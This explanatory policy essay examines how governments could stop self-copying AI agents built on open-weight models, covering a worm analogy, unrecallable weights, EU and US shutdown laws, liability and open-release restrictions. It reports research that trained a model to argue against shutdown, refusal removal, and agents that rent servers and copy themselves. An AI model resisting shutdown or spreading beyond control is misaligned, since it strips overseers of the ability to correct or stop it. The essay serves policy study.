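The computer worm Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of computers. In early versions, each copy generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed a coalition to register or block the addresses first. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition began blocking those too.

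The coalition largely cut the worm's authors off from it, and they eventually abandoned it. But Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Infections even seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers.

An AI agent should be easier to remove in one respect. Conficker was a small program that cost its hosts almost nothing, so they had little reason to notice it. Even a small open model occupies an expensive processor, and a copy on a rented machine stops when the rent goes unpaid. (A copy that consists only of a harness, like most of those in the Toronto experiment, would be nearly as easy to overlook as Conficker.)

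An agent would be harder to deal with in another respect. Conficker's copies waited for orders, so blocking the addresses where they looked for those orders made most copies harmless without removing them. An agent decides for itself what to do next, so it would keep working after losing contact with its maker. Defenders would have to clean up every infected machine, which they failed to do with Conficker.

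### Why nobody can recall released weights

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order to Moonshot AI could disable Kimi K3 worldwide. The company could shut down its own service and delete the download page, but anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

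*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains how this narrows a government's options. Barnett asks whether governments could still impose an international halt to advanced AI development if they came to want one. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt.

Governments can act most easily before a model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, so inspectors need to watch only large data centres. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to watch the company, even if it never releases the weights. The company could promise to delete the weights but could not prove to a rival country that it had, because training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

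Publishing a model's weights makes stopping such an agent a much larger task, because the model may run on just a few processors. Governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere, including ones they don't know about. If a company shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still keep the weights from spreading, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

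If the model can also rent computers, copy itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down, the authorities have to pursue the agents as well as the people running them. Barnett mentions extreme countermeasures discussed in a RAND report, such as disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or trying to shut down the whole internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. He calls the release of a dangerous or autonomous model "almost impossible" to reverse, unlike a country's refusal to accept inspections, which he considers reversible.

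These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the basic point about copying is hard to dispute. It is less clear which models the argument applies to. Barnett accepts that some self-copying systems could spread widely but not cause large-scale harm, and the open models of 2026 are probably among them. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, or to help build one that is. Regulators would therefore have to predict what people will achieve by modifying a model over the following years. Barnett argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. Acting early is reasonable if the danger is real, but it would also hold back some models that turned out to be harmless.

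### The EU AI Act and people who modify models

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based, so it can apply to Chinese developers. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but recalling published weights would only stop further official downloads.

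Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Making a model resist shutdown takes far less computation than that. Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to argue against being switched off. Alibaba had originally trained the model, which has about 8 billion weights, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, that took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold of one third is about 6 × 10^23. The researchers' training took at most two and a half hours. On one processor performing an assumed 10^15 operations a second, that is at most 9 × 10^18 operations, less than a sixty-thousandth of the threshold, and abliteration requires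 no training.

The test makes sense for its main purpose of sparing companies that adapt a model from the duties of those that build one. But the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the model's response to shutdown commands. Under this test, a person who makes a shutdown-resistant derivative would almost never count as the provider of a new model.

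The Act also requires developers of finished AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to give the people overseeing them a stop button or something similar. This could help against a badly designed commercial agent, but somebody who wanted an unstoppable agent would leave the button out.

### Shutdown duties in California and Congress

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies under their control. It would also have required cloud companies to be able to shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models. An agent running on one or two processors would not have bought enough to trigger this requirement.

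Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a different bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury, but does not require them to maintain a way to shut a model down.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under a draft dated ten days earlier, a covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take these steps and fine it up to $20 million a day if it refused. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government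 would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The bill would cover a company only if it ran a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offered that system to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt.

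The draft bill neither bans nor exempts open weights. It mentions how a developer releases weights only as one factor for the department to consider when it updates the bill's definitions each year. A developer that published weights without running a service would fall outside the bill. A developer that published weights and also ran a service would have to be able to switch off that service, but it could not switch off other people's copies even if the law required it.

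Someone running an agent on a rented server would be far below the bill's revenue threshold. The bill would probably not cover the server's owner either, if that company rented out machines without offering the model itself.

The bill's first example of an incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system. An agent modified to resist shutdown could cause such an incident if the model it was built on had cost enough to develop, but the bill would not require any company to stop the agent.

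This gap probably reflects the sponsors' concerns. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill within the year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

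Some critics doubt that the bill would work even for closed models. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government very probably could not use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, after which the sponsors would have to introduce a new one. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help a new bill's chances. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), some AI laws have support in both parties, but divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

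A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This could matter more for open models than a kill switch, because blocking a model before its release could keep the weights from spreading, which a kill switch cannot do afterwards.

### When the launcher is unknown, dead or unable to stop it

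People who lose control of a program they released can still be guilty of a crime. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. A friend helped him send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. A jury convicted him of computer crime. The appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into other people's computers without permission, not that he meant to cause damage.

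By the same reasoning, someone who told an agent to spread by breaking into computers could be guilty even if the later damage surprised them. The law is less clear about someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who gave an agent a lawful task and left it alone. A victim might argue that the operator was negligent, and the case would be stronger if the operator had deliberately removed every way of stopping the agent.

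A defendant's death ends a prosecution, but in most legal systems victims can still claim against the estate. Such a claim won't help much if the money is in a wallet only the agent can use.

If nobody knows who launched the agent, the victims have no obvious person to sue. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers giving such agents a limited legal personality, like that of a company. A court could then fine the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance. The paper warns that makers might arrange for the agent to take the blame in their place. It favors letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and holding responsible anyone who materially helped it or profited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

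The second part of that proposal is more useful. An anonymous maker who wanted to cause harm would not buy insurance for the agent, and a court order can't move Bitcoin without the key. But hosts, exchanges and stablecoin issuers can be found and have something to lose. European law already protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material that its customers store, but once the company learns of the material, it has to act quickly to keep that protection. A victim's first useful step may therefore be to notify the host, even if no court ever identifies the maker.

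A victim might also sue the original developer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Those developers ran the chatbot as their own service, but the developer of an open model could argue that a stranger had changed its product and removed the safeguards. New EU rules on defective products will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They count software as a product and can treat a person who substantially modifies it as the manufacturer, but they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the modifier is anonymous, the victim may have nobody to claim compensation from.

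### Should governments restrict the most capable open releases?

These gaps are a strong argument for acting before release. Once the weights are public, whoever modifies the model probably works on too small a scale for the law to cover, whoever launches the agent may be impossible to find, and the developer can't take the model back. Before release, a regulator can deal with a company that it can find and that holds the only copies. A restriction could also apply only to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, leaving the thousands of weaker open models unaffected.

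Opponents reply that independent researchers need the weights. Much of what is known about removing refusals and training models to resist shutdown comes from people who altered open models without asking the developer. Most of that work used small models, which a narrow restriction would not affect. But researchers would find it harder to check whether the results hold for the most capable models, and would have to rely more on what companies chose to tell them.

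Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. A company that keeps its models closed can solve part of this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the company decides which defenders to trust. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models protect against governments that might interfere with access to information, and that restrictions on these models are currently a greater danger than their security risks.

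Competition is another reason to allow open releases. The leading American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report that Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Companies also like being able to adapt a model to their own data. A ban would leave many of them dependent on a few suppliers, some of which have lobbied for tighter rules on open models.

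The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent experts had evaluated the risks. Evaluating models before release is an advantage, but the proposal depends on finding models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute admits that this range may be narrow.

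In the United States, a licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The most serious practical objection to restricting releases is that other countries may release equally capable models anyway. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren notes that this figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. Barnett accepts that restraint has to be international and suggests starting with an agreement between the United States and China that lets each check the other's compliance. Without one, American restrictions might still delay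 the release of a model more capable than any China had published. But Chinese companies already publish the strongest open models, so restricting only American developers would barely change what someone could download to build an agent.
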